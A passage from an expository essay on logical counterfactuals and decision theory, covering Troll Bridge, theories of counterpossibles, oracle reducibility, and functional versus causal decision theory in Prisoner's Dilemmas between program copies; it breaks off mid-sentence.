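The agent takes the large box alone and gets $10, as the matching hypothesis predicted. But if the traders have bet on what each act would bring, the bets on taking both boxes remain open. A market that gives most weight to the hypothesis that the contents are independent of the choice now values taking both boxes at $11, and nothing will ever prove that value wrong. A trader who bet on $1 has probably lost that money for good, so the better hypothesis does not prevail.

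A conditional bet, by contrast, returns the traders' money if the condition turns out false. Only bets on the act the agent took count, and the matching hypothesis wins all of those, which is why Demski wants to use conditional bets. But the usual way to construct one, by combining a bet on "crossing and +10" with a hedge against not crossing, gives the same price as the ratio formula. A proof that crossing implies −10 makes the bet on "crossing and +10" worthless, so the Troll Bridge problem returns.

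He therefore proposes a conditional contract that isn't built out of other bets. It pays if the agent crosses and gets +10, loses if the agent crosses and gets anything else, and returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. Its price needn't fall when someone proves that crossing implies −10. A trader who bets against that proof loses money only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, so if that never happens, traders can keep making the bet without losing money. The agent probably still needs Nesov's rule, because when it is certain not to take an act, bets conditional on that act are refunded and provide no evidence about it. But the rule no longer guarantees failure at Troll Bridge. If the agent crosses although PA has proved that crossing brings −10, we can't conclude that Nesov's rule made it cross, because it may have crossed because of the contract's price.

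This is a large departure from ordinary probability theory. Philosophers who object to defining conditional probability as a ratio usually reject the definition only where the ratio is 0/0. Demski would also give up the inference from "A implies B" to certainty in B given A. He hasn't constructed the contracts in detail, and says that when he discussed them with Garrabrant and Eisenstat, they couldn't quickly work out how to fit them into logical induction.

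A reader also asked how such an agent should think about crossing. An agent that is stuck with the belief that crossing brings +10 does well at this bridge, but not because it has reasoned well. The reader wanted the agent's expectation to depend on how likely it thinks PA is to be consistent. At 99%, with the original payoffs, that would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's contracts permit a price of 9.8, but the proposal does not yet explain how the agent would arrive at it. Other approaches suppose that logic itself is different, or that the agent has different source code, instead of reading the conditional as an implication about a fixed program.

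## A machine that decides the halting problem

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but computability theorists ask what else we could decide if one could. Martin Davis introduced the subject in a 1958 textbook with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?", and P is often a problem that provably has no solution. Supposing that P has a solution is like supposing that a program returns something it provably doesn't return. If computability theorists can tell which conditionals of this kind are true, a logic for impossible antecedents might let us do the same for output counterfactuals.

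Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that they can. His examples amount to these two:

- If the halting problem were decidable, the validity problem would be decidable.
- If the halting problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers each of its yes-or-no questions correctly in a finite time. The validity problem asks whether a given sentence of predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is true under every interpretation. We can write a program that searches for a proof of the sentence and stops if it finds one. This program halts exactly when the sentence is valid, so anyone who could answer questions about halting could also answer questions about validity. Theorists say that the validity problem is *reducible* to the halting problem. Arithmetical truth, the problem of whether a given sentence about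 whole numbers is true, is not reducible to it. Theorists therefore accept the conditional about validity and reject the one about arithmetic. (Jenny's own antecedent is that the validity problem is decidable, but the halting problem is also reducible to the validity problem, so the verdicts are the same.)

Jenny argues that these antecedents are impossible because algorithms are abstract objects, which exist necessarily or not at all. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 mailing-list discussion of his argument, Vladik Kreinovich pointed out that a perfect time machine and unlimited time would let us check whether a program halts. Jenny allows that a deity might know which programs halt, but denies that the deity could find out by following an algorithm. Timothy Chow objected that "algorithm", unlike "integer" and "Turing machine", is not a mathematically precise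 notion, so it is less clear that algorithms exist necessarily or not at all. We can avoid most of this dispute by reading "decidable" as "decidable by a Turing machine", so that the antecedent contradicts a theorem.

### The case for vacuous truth

On Lewis's definition, both conditionals are true, because the halting problem isn't decidable in any possible world. Philosophers call the view that all counterpossibles are true *vacuism*. Williamson defends it with several arguments in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. The shortest starts from the principle that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A can't hold at all, so it can't hold without B, whatever B is.

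Lewis had a separate argument for antecedents that contradict themselves. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. If A were true, A would be true.
2. A contradicts itself, so in classical logic it implies any sentence C. (The proof-searching agents ran into trouble through the same principle.)
3. Whatever follows logically from something that would be true if A were true would also be true if A were true.
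4. So if A were true, C would be true.

Anyone who accepts classical logic and wants to avoid the conclusion has to give up step 3. But this step describes how people normally reason from a supposition, and mathematicians rely on it in proofs by contradiction. Suppose p is the largest prime. Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so p! + 1 would have no prime factor but itself and would be prime. It is also larger than p, so it would not be prime. Williamson thinks we should accept both counterfactuals, since they report sound mathematical reasoning. If we could object that arithmetic might work differently if there were a largest prime, we would have to question such proofs whenever someone states them as counterfactuals.

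Vacuism does not imply that we may assert any counterpossible we like. Williamson's example is "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5". On his view this is true, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have used it to shorten his proof, because he couldn't have known it before proving the theorem. Similarly, a vacuist can say that theorists assert the conditional about validity because they know how to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to the other.

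Vacuists have more trouble explaining why theorists *deny* the conditional about arithmetic. Williamson suggests that people evaluate a conditional by supposing the antecedent and then judging the consequent, a method that usually works but goes wrong when the antecedent is impossible. He compares the conditional to "every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true because there are no golden mountains. Jenny replies that vacuism would leave computability theorists with nothing to study. If "X is reducible to Y" means that X would be decidable if Y were, vacuism makes every undecidable problem reducible to every other. He thinks philosophers should revise their theory of counterfactuals rather than conclude that an established branch of mathematics has no subject.

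### Worlds where the impossible happens

The main alternative adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. Daniel Nolan developed the idea in 1997, and Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, give a simple version of it. At possible worlds, "not", "and" and "or" work as usual. At an impossible world, the model lists separately whether each sentence is true, so "A and B" can be true there while A is false. For each antecedent A, a relation R_A links a world w to the worlds that matter when someone at w supposes A. The truth clause is:

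"If A were true, B would be true" is true at a possible world w exactly when B is true at every world that R_A links to w.

Berto and colleagues then add constraints:

- A is true at every world that R_A links to w.
- If A is already true at w, then R_A links w to itself.
- If A is possible, R_A links possible worlds only to possible worlds.

The constraint that links w to itself guarantees that if A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true. It therefore also supports proof by contradiction, because if B would be true if A were, but B is false, then A must be false. The last constraint, Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, means that impossible worlds don't affect ordinary counterfactuals, which keep their usual logic. Step 3 of Lewis's argument fails only for impossible antecedents.

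Berto and colleagues say that context determines which facts speakers hold fixed. In the middle of the proof that there is no largest prime, people hold fixed the facts about adding and multiplying, so both counterfactuals about p! + 1 are true. In a conversation about what the world would be like if numbers ran out, those counterfactuals might not be true. Williamson objects that one could dismiss almost any valid argument by appealing to context. He adds that if context could make us stop holding arithmetic fixed, the contradiction at the end of the proof should do so, yet the proof remains convincing. This is a good reason to think that people hold arithmetic fixed during proofs, but it doesn't show that they do so in every context.

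Williamson also objects that critics of vacuism can't always replace a name in a counterfactual with another name for the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so "if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus" seems to imply that it would have hit Phosphorus. But critics of vacuism accept "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" and reject "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", though only one name has changed. Williamson thinks that such a change can matter in sentences about what people believe, but not in sentences about what would have happened.

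Berto and colleagues reply that the substitution is safe at possible worlds. The rocket could have continued on its course, so only possible worlds matter and the inference is valid. The substitution can fail only when the antecedent is impossible, as in the supposition that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. They also say it can fail in sentences that are not about beliefs or other representations, and cite philosophical work on what makes a fact obtain.

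This matters for programs because "3 × 3" and "9" name the same number. With unrestricted substitution, "if 3 × 3 were 10" means the same as "if 9 were 10", so a supposition about one multiplication becomes a supposition about the identity of two numbers. Williamson finds it implausible that "if" should be sensitive to names only when the antecedent is impossible. That is a real objection to restricting substitution, though perhaps a weaker one for programs, where we already distinguish an instruction to multiply 3 by 3 from the number it produces.

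### Two kinds of impossibility

Supposing that water is not H₂O seems less drastic than supposing that it is both raining and not raining. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that existing theories often treat the two suppositions alike, and so abandon logic even where it would still be useful. Their system, SCP, divides all worlds into a set N of normal worlds, where classical logic holds, and a set I of anti-logical worlds, where it need not hold. Within N, one relation links each world to those that are metaphysically possible relative to it, and a wider relation links it to those that are logically possible. □M and □L stand for metaphysical and logical necessity.

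A selection function f takes a normal world w and an antecedent A and returns a set of worlds. "If A were true, B would be true" is true at w exactly when B is true at every world in f(w, A). A must be true at every selected world, and further constraints depend on the kind of antecedent.

| Antecedent | Huang and Wen's example | Where the selected worlds must be | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
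| Metaphysically possible | "I missed the bus" | Among the metaphysically possible worlds | All metaphysical necessities, such as "water is H₂O" |
| Only logically possible | "Water is XYZ" | In N | Classical logic |
| Logically impossible | "Hobbes squared the circle" | Anywhere the antecedent is true, so in I | Only the antecedent itself |

Huang and Wen prove that their axioms for SCP are sound and complete, so the theorems are exactly the formulas that hold at every normal world of every model. They also prove that any formula that fails in some model fails in a finite one. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a formula is a theorem, even when it is about impossible antecedents.

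One of their smaller results seems to be a slip. To show that a metaphysical necessity can fail at a logically possible world, they state that □L(□Mφ → φ) is not valid. But □Mφ → φ is one of their axioms, and one of their rules puts □L in front of any theorem. The inference from □Mφ to □Lφ does fail in their models, which is enough for their purpose.

SCP lets f return the empty set, in which case the conditional is again vacuously true. An extension, SCP1, forbids this and also makes all normal worlds logically possible relative to one another. Huang and Wen prove that SCP1 is also sound, complete and decidable. Their claim that it ensures counterpossibles are not trivially true is too strong for logically impossible antecedents, because f can satisfy the new rule by selecting a single anti-logical world where every sentence is true, which makes every conditional with that antecedent true.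 The two axioms that SCP1 adds apply only to logically possible antecedents, so SCP1 allows "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" to be false but doesn't require it.

Neither system includes Berto and colleagues' rule about linking a world to itself, so in both, B can be false even when A and "if A were true, B would be true" are both true. Someone using either system for proofs by contradiction would have to add that rule.

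French, Girard and Ripley took another approach in *Classical Counterpossibles* (2022), which Huang and Wen cite for its classification of these logics. It describes four theories that combine classical logic with non-vacuism to different degrees. Two rule out vacuously true counterfactuals, and the other two permit them when the antecedent is inconceivable as well as impossible. The theories differ in how they restrict the interaction between necessity and counterfactuals. SCP instead separates two kinds of necessity, which determine how much logic still holds under a supposition.

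### If the squaring program returned 10

This program returns 9 on input 3:

```
def square(n):
    return n * n
```

What would follow if the program returned 10 on input 3? If the question is about a machine, the ordinary theory of counterfactuals applies, because a damaged chip could make the machine display 10. The theory also applies if we allow the program to have had a different text. The question is hard when we suppose that this same text, correctly executed, returns 10.

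A vacuist says that every conditional with this antecedent is true, so if it returned 10 on 3, it would return 16 on 4 and also 17. If we allow impossible worlds, the answer depends on which ones we consider. Here are three candidates.

| What is different | square(3) | square(4) | Another program that returns 3 * 3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the product 3 × 3 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Every square is one larger | 10 | 17 | 11 |
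| Only what this program returns on 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

The world in which every square is one larger preserves the rule of ordinary arithmetic that (n + 1)² is always 2n + 1 more than n². If 3² is 10, this rule makes 4² equal to 10 + 7 = 17. In the last world, multiplication works normally and the program runs without error, but its output is still wrong.

We could also try to keep all of arithmetic. Then 3 × 3 is both 9 and 10, so 9 = 10, and subtracting 9 from each side gives 0 = 1. Every number then equals every other, and the program returns 16, 17 and everything else on input 4. Williamson uses the same reasoning about someone who answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. He challenges the seemingly true claim that this person would still have got the sum wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. He argues that 0 would then be 1, so someone with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues reply that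 his argument relies on facts about subtraction that the supposition gives us reason to drop. The reply is fair, but they don't say which facts about squares to keep when we drop 3 × 3 = 9.

SCP doesn't settle this either. Its language treats "the program returns 10 on 3" as a unit with no internal arithmetic, so the modeler has to decide whether it is logically possible. It is possible if only the laws of pure logic count, since they don't fix what "×" means, and the selected worlds are then in N. If a program also has only one output for each input in every normal world, we can conclude in SCP1 that if the program returned 10 on 3, it would not return 9. But Huang and Wen count squaring the circle as a logical impossibility, although it is mathematics that rules it out. By that standard, the worlds where the squaring program returns 10 on 3 belong in I, and it doesn't even follow that if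 it returned 10, it would return 10 or 11.

### What could make one impossible world closer than another

Berto and colleagues note that R_A need not represent similarity between worlds, and Huang and Wen place no ordering on the worlds that f selects. In both logics, we can derive what follows from a given R_A or f. But to give a particular counterfactual about a program's output a truth value, we still need a way to choose R_A or f, such as a closeness ordering.

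Jenny's examples show that we can't evaluate these counterfactuals by considering every world where the antecedent is true. Theorists accept "if the halting problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable", but this becomes false if we add "and arithmetical truth were decidable" to the antecedent. A true strict conditional would stay true after the addition, because it already covers every world where the original antecedent is true.

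For computability, the ordering of worlds comes from mathematics. Each of Jenny's worlds is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. If a collection contains a problem, it also contains every problem reducible to it, and if it contains two problems, it contains their combination. The actual world is the smallest collection, containing only the problems that really are decidable. One world is closer to the actual world than another if its collection is a proper subset of the other's. The closest world where the halting problem is decidable therefore contains only the problems reducible to the halting problem, which include validity but not arithmetical truth. Classical logic holds at all these worlds, so a conditional whose antecedent is an outright contradiction is still vacuously true.

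This ordering does not help with the squaring program. A function that returns 10 for input 3 and the correct square for every other input is as computable as the real squaring function, and none of Jenny's worlds changes what any particular program returns.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed a more general ordering in 2013. Roughly, an impossible world is closer if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications a speaker could recognise without investigation. Williamson doubts that counting sentences can work when the worlds contain infinitely many. In the squaring case, changing only 3 × 3 already conflicts with infinitely many sentences, such as "3 × 3 + 1 = 10" and "3 × 3 + 2 = 11". We could instead count changed squares, which favours the world where only 3 × 3 changes, or check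 which world keeps the rule about successive squares, which favours the other. The line `return n * n` gives no reason to prefer either method.

### The impossible fact as an extra input

Perhaps computability theorists don't need impossible worlds. An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine that can consult an oracle, such as the halting oracle in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm. Some machine of this kind can decide validity with a halting oracle, but none can decide arithmetical truth with one. This is an ordinary theorem about what a program would return if it received the oracle's answers as an extra input, so it supposes nothing impossible.

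Jenny accepts that this restatement gives the right truth values, but objects that it leaves out how people come to understand reducibility. In his 1967 textbook, Hartley Rogers first considers a narrower definition, then rejects it because it misses a case in which one problem is intuitively reducible to another. Readers can follow his reasoning only if they already have an intuitive notion of reducibility, which Rogers explains by asking what we could calculate given any *method* for calculating something else. This is good evidence that the counterfactual guided the choice of definition, but weaker evidence that theorists still need the counterfactual now that they have the definition.

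The restatement does drop part of the original supposition. Suppose that `halts` is an ordinary program that decides the halting problem, and consider this one:

```
def trouble(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

If we run `trouble` on its own text, it halts exactly when it doesn't halt. This contradiction is the standard proof that `halts` can't exist. If `halts` is a call to an oracle, the contradiction disappears, because `trouble` is then an oracle machine and the oracle decides halting only for ordinary programs. Jenny's model avoids the contradiction in the same way. At his closest world, the "halting problem" is still about ordinary programs, and "decidable" means "decidable with a halting oracle". His counterfactuals about what else would be decidable are therefore true exactly when the corresponding oracle theorems are.

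Other restatements fail, including one that replaces the oracle with a machine that takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine could decide any problem whose "yes" cases an ordinary program can list. But there are two undecidable problems of this kind, neither of which is reducible to the other. If physics allowed such a machine for one, it would presumably allow one for the other, and the restatement would wrongly imply that each is reducible to the other.

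The squaring program can have something like an oracle too, if we let it look up its products in a table that it receives as an input:

```
def square(n, times):
    return times(n, n)
```

Given a table that lists 10 for 3 × 3, this program returns 10 on input 3 without contradiction. Supposing that the halting problem is decidable determines every answer in the oracle, but supposing that the program returns 10 on input 3 determines only one entry in the table. On input 4, the program could return 16 or 17, depending on the entry for 4 × 4. It is also a different program from the one we asked about, which has no table and still computes `3 * 3` as 9. If another program contains `3 * 3`, we have to decide whether to give it the same table.

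## Two copies of one program in a Prisoner's Dilemma

When we suppose that a program returns a different output, we have to decide whether other programs that do the same calculation would change too. This matters a great deal when two machines run the same program and each machine's payoff depends on what both do.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff. Soares and Fallenstein use the following payoffs, shown for one player.

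| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This player defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the players are two copies of a deterministic program, running in separate rooms on the same input, and each knows the other is a copy. Unless a machine malfunctions, they both cooperate or both defect. Say they both defect and get 1 each. What would one copy have got if it had cooperated? The answer is 0 if the other copy would still have defected, and 2 if it would have cooperated too.

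### One act or one output

We get the answer 0 by intervening on one machine's physical act. In a causal model of the game, both acts affect the payoffs, but neither affects the other, so setting one act leaves the other unchanged. Causal decision theory compares acts in this way. If the other copy cooperates with probability p whatever this copy does, the average payoffs are:

cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

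defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so the agent doesn't even need to estimate p.

We get the answer 2 by intervening on the output of the algorithm that both machines run. Soares and Fallenstein draw a "logical graph" with a node A() for this output and arrows from it to both acts. If we set A() to "cooperate", both copies cooperate and each gets 2, whereas if we set it to "defect", both defect and each gets 1. An agent that compares outputs this way cooperates.

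Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make this intervention the basis of a general theory. Their rule differs from the causal one mainly in which variable the agent sets:

causal: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

functional: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for the average, V for the payoff, x for what the agent has observed, and "do" for an intervention. P contains the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The variable FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of the agent's own decision function on those inputs. The agent can include this variable in its model without knowing the variable's value.

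The two rules also use observations differently. A causal agent updates its probabilities on the observation x, while a functional agent uses x only to determine which output to set. So a functional agent that sees a full transparent box can still suppose that the box would probably be empty if the agent's output on "full" were "both boxes".

The graph G includes more than causal connections. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if they both compute it. Their example is two distant calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can expect the other to display it too, although neither affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, the note depends on the display. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend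 on each other. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still have been pink.

This last example separates functional decision theory from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating with a copy, since cooperating is good news about what the copy does. But it can go wrong when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example in which an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

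- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The message explains all this. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does not prevent a scandal. A policy of paying costs about $100.2 million on average, and refusing costs $0.6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case about termites, in which a functional agent refuses because its graph has no arrow from its decision function to the termites.

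### The case for defecting

Many decision theorists, including David Lewis and James Joyce, hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy. Their argument, which doesn't assume that the copies might act differently, is that one machine's act won't change what the other does. Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

Causal decision theorists can agree that cooperating pairs do better than defecting pairs. They explain this by saying that cooperators face better opponents. On their view, a cooperator gets 2 because the other machine cooperates, but it does not cause that cooperation and would have got 3 by defecting.

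This is like their reply about the transparent boxes, that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could reward agents for always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make the rule a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but reply that the usual predictor responds only to the act it expects, whatever reasoning leads to it. This answers the charge that the problem is unfair, but not the claim that each copy would have got more by defecting.

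The best choice depends on whether the programmer makes it before or after the copying. If a programmer can change one machine after the copying, making it defect raises its payoff, since the other machine's code stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein agree that causal decision theory is right about this case. A programmer who writes the code before the copying decides for both machines and should make them cooperate.

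A causal agent that can rewrite its own code agrees with the earlier programmer. It turns itself into a cooperator before the copying, because this causes both copies to cooperate and brings 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, each copy can rewrite only itself, and neither does. The theory's advice changes even though the agent's preferences don't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious defect, because they think a correct theory should recommend its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational. This position is not unreasonable, since the agent can affect what both machines do before the copying, but only what one does afterwards.

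The objection that seems harder to answer concerns predictions the agent knows are accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a traveller who must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has perfectly predicted which city she will choose and will be waiting there. She values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed while she considers each city, so at least one city seems to offer an even chance of survival or better. Someone then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Choosing by the coin would give her an even chance, but she turns it down because it seems to her to add nothing, even though she knows that Death will be wherever she decides to go.

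Causal theorists can object that functional decision theory requires agents to suppose a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic machine has only one act it can take, so causal theorists also ask it to suppose something that can't happen. This reply is only partly right, because a faulty circuit could make one copy cooperate, while no fault could change what the function returns. But, as with the cosmic ray, an agent shouldn't base its choice on what would happen if its circuits failed.

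For exact copies, both suppositions have clear consequences. If one machine had acted differently, the other would still have acted as it did, but if the function's output had been different, both machines would have acted differently. Causal and functional theorists can agree on both claims and still disagree about which one should guide a choice.

### An opponent who usually matches

The opponent needn't be a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe one who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want, the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and also on a random variable X, which determines whether the opponent matches. Setting the algorithm's output leaves X unchanged, so the averages are:

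cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

If the opponent makes the same choice with probability q, the expected value of cooperating is 2q and that of defecting is 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 0.75.

| Chance that the opponent matches | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

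Soares and Fallenstein think situations like the one in the 90% row could arise between an artificial agent and its programmers, who understand it well enough to predict it most of the time. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting in every row, because 2p + 1 is more than 2p.

How often two players matched doesn't show which graph is right. Suppose an agent has cooperated in 80 of 100 games against an opponent who always cooperates. They matched 80% of the time, but the opponent's act doesn't depend on the agent's. In the next game, cooperating would bring the agent 2 and defecting would bring 3. To use the table, the agent has to know that the opponent would also have matched it 80% of the time if the agent's algorithm had a different output, which is a counterfactual claim.

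### Recognising the algorithm

To draw a logical graph, someone has to find the agent's algorithm in the world. A sufficiently detailed description of the world would list molecules or transistors, with none labelled "the algorithm". Causal decision theory has a smaller version of this problem, because it treats an act as a single node although many parts produce it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that might overheat if it calculates for too long. A model that leaves out the transistors may miss this side effect of choosing one act over another.

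Functional decision theory also has to recognise the same algorithm elsewhere, perhaps in a different programming language or in deliberately confusing code. Here are two versions of a simple program, where `value` is some procedure that returns a number:

```
def first(game):
    if value("cooperate", game) > value("defect", game):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"

def second(game):
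    if value("defect", game) >= value("cooperate", game):
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

The two programs compute the same function, and a reader can see this within a minute. But no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. Soares and Fallenstein mention that researchers have built agents that do something vaguely similar to recognising copies of themselves in some restricted settings. For real machines, it is also unclear whether a physical process computes one determinate function at all.

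Exact copies can still receive different inputs, for instance if each is told which room it is in. Setting the program's output for one room then doesn't settle its output for the other, so Yudkowsky and Soares, like Dai, prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a policy, which gives an output for every input. Choosing a policy doesn't help when the opponent's program is only similar to the agent's.

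### How far a change spreads

Even if we have found every copy of the algorithm, other programs may still be connected with it. For example, a program that runs the agent's code and repeats the result will change its output if the agent's output changes. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to programs that tend to agree with the agent's program without referring to it, and to other agents that rely on an imperfect model of the agent. They say we need a better idea of how changing one logical fact can "affect" another.

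Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation, written true(φ), that takes any logical sentence φ and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a situation in which φ is true. It would give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operation, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph G and apply the ordinary "do" operator to it. They describe working out G from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Schwarz criticizes them for the same gap, saying that they don't explain how to compute the probability of an outcome if a function returned something it doesn't.

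They defend going ahead anyway by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either this sentence or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can reason about a sentence that may be impossible. It is weaker evidence that they can reason about one they know is impossible, since nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true.

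A coin example shows why probabilities alone don't supply the missing graph. Someone guesses heads, and a fair coin lands tails. If the guess had been tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. This answer changes the guess, A, and holds the coin's result, C, fixed.

Another quantity, A XOR C, is 1 if the guess and the result differ and 0 if they match. It was in fact 1. If we change the guess to tails and hold A XOR C fixed, the guess and the result must still differ, so the coin would have landed heads.

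| | Guess | Coin | A XOR C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | heads | tails | 1 |
| Guess changed, C held fixed | tails | tails | 0 |
| Guess changed, A XOR C held fixed | tails | heads | 1 |

The probabilities don't favor either answer. Because the coin is fair and the guess doesn't influence it, C and A XOR C are both independent of the guess. A rule of holding the simpler quantity fixed wouldn't settle the matter, because which quantity is simpler depends on the description. If we start with A and X, where X is A XOR C, then C is the more complicated quantity, A XOR X. We hold C fixed because we know that guesses don't affect how coins land. When A and C are the outputs of two programs, we may know how likely each combination is without having comparable knowledge of what depends on what.

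The two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma present the same choice of what to hold fixed. Let A be one copy's act and O the other's, and suppose both defect. Changing A to "cooperate" while holding O fixed gives the causal theorist's answer, a payoff of 0. Changing A while holding A XOR O fixed makes O "cooperate" too, which gives the functional theorist's answer, a payoff of 2. Holding the XOR fixed is at least a serious option for the copies, though it was absurd for the coin.

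In this case, the probabilities do distinguish O from A XOR O. The copies always match, so A carries information about O but none about A XOR O. However, preserving correlations can't always be right, because preserving one led an agent to pay the blackmailer. The reason to hold the XOR fixed here is that both machines run the same text, which is information about how the two acts come about.

### Replacing the program

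If the trouble comes from supposing that a program returns something it doesn't, we could change the program instead. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to do this. Let A be the agent's program, which returns 0, and let B be a larger program that describes the world and contains A. To find what would happen if the agent returned 1, we replace A inside B with a program that returns 1 and run the modified B. This is an intervention on the program's text, like holding a register at a value, and it involves no contradiction.

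A critic in the discussion objected that the original problem was precisely what it means to "replace all instances" of a program. The program may occur in several places, or in modified but logically equivalent forms. To catch the modified forms, we might first rewrite B as an equivalent program C in which they all appear as exact copies of A. But the critic pointed out that the following two statements are then equivalent:

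- We can prove that if A() = 1, then B() = 2.
- There is a program C, provably equivalent to B, that returns 2 if we replace every exact copy of A in it with 1.

To see this, suppose we can prove the implication. Then C can be the program "if A() = 1, return 2, and otherwise run B". It is provably equivalent to B, and it returns 2 once we replace A with 1. Conversely, suppose such a C exists. If A returned 1, replacing it with 1 would change nothing, so C would return 2, and so would B.

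If we can freely rewrite B before replacing A, vacuous truth therefore returns. For example, suppose A() is 0 and B returns 1. We can rewrite B to return 1 + 99 × A(), which is still 1, but replacing A() with 1 in that program gives 100. The proposal's author also noticed this and called the freedom to rewrite B too permissive.

The author suggested replacing only the parts already in B that are provably equivalent to A. This rules out the trick with 99 × A() and leaves B unchanged if it contains nothing equivalent to A. But it can still replace too much. If A takes no input and returns 0, it is provably equivalent to every part of B that always returns 0. For example, if B includes the payoff table at the start of this section, the replacement would change the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 1. Requiring the parts to work like A would avoid this, but someone would have to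 specify how similar they must be.

The critic also asked what a "subprogram" would be if the world were a Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Such a grid can contain computers that run their own programs. The author replied that functional decision theory also has to identify those programs, so the proposal doesn't introduce this problem. The reply seems right. Replacement avoids the contradiction, but we still have to find the agent's program in the world and decide how far the change extends.

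Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related idea for much the same reason. An agent could ask what would happen if it decided using a different function, f, instead of its actual function, d. This supposition is consistent, but a predictor will have examined d. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must also suppose that everyone who predicts d makes the prediction that would be right for f. It then needs to know how predictions of d would change if d behaved differently.

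### Embedded equilibria

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids the impossible supposition by making the agent uncertain about itself. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible *universes*, each of which describes how the agent and everything around it behave. It predicts its own acts as well as what it will observe. If it thinks that another player probably runs a similar program, its own act is evidence about the other player's act.

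Here is a small example with three possible universes for a single game.

| Universe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both players cooperate | 0.45 |
| Both players defect | 0.45 |
| Each player tosses a separate fair coin | 0.10 |

The agent cooperates with probability 0.5: 0.45 from the universe where both cooperate and 0.05 from the universe with the coins. Both players cooperate with probability 0.475. So if the agent cooperates, the other player does too with probability 0.475/0.5, or 0.95, and cooperating is worth 1.9. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability only 0.05, and defecting is worth 1.1, so the agent cooperates. If it used causal interventions, its act wouldn't change the probabilities of the universes, so the other player would cooperate with probability 0.5 either way. Defecting would then be worth 2 and cooperating 1.

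Meulemans and colleagues use this to revise a central idea of game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others' strategies stay the same. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because either player could gain by defecting alone. They define two alternatives:

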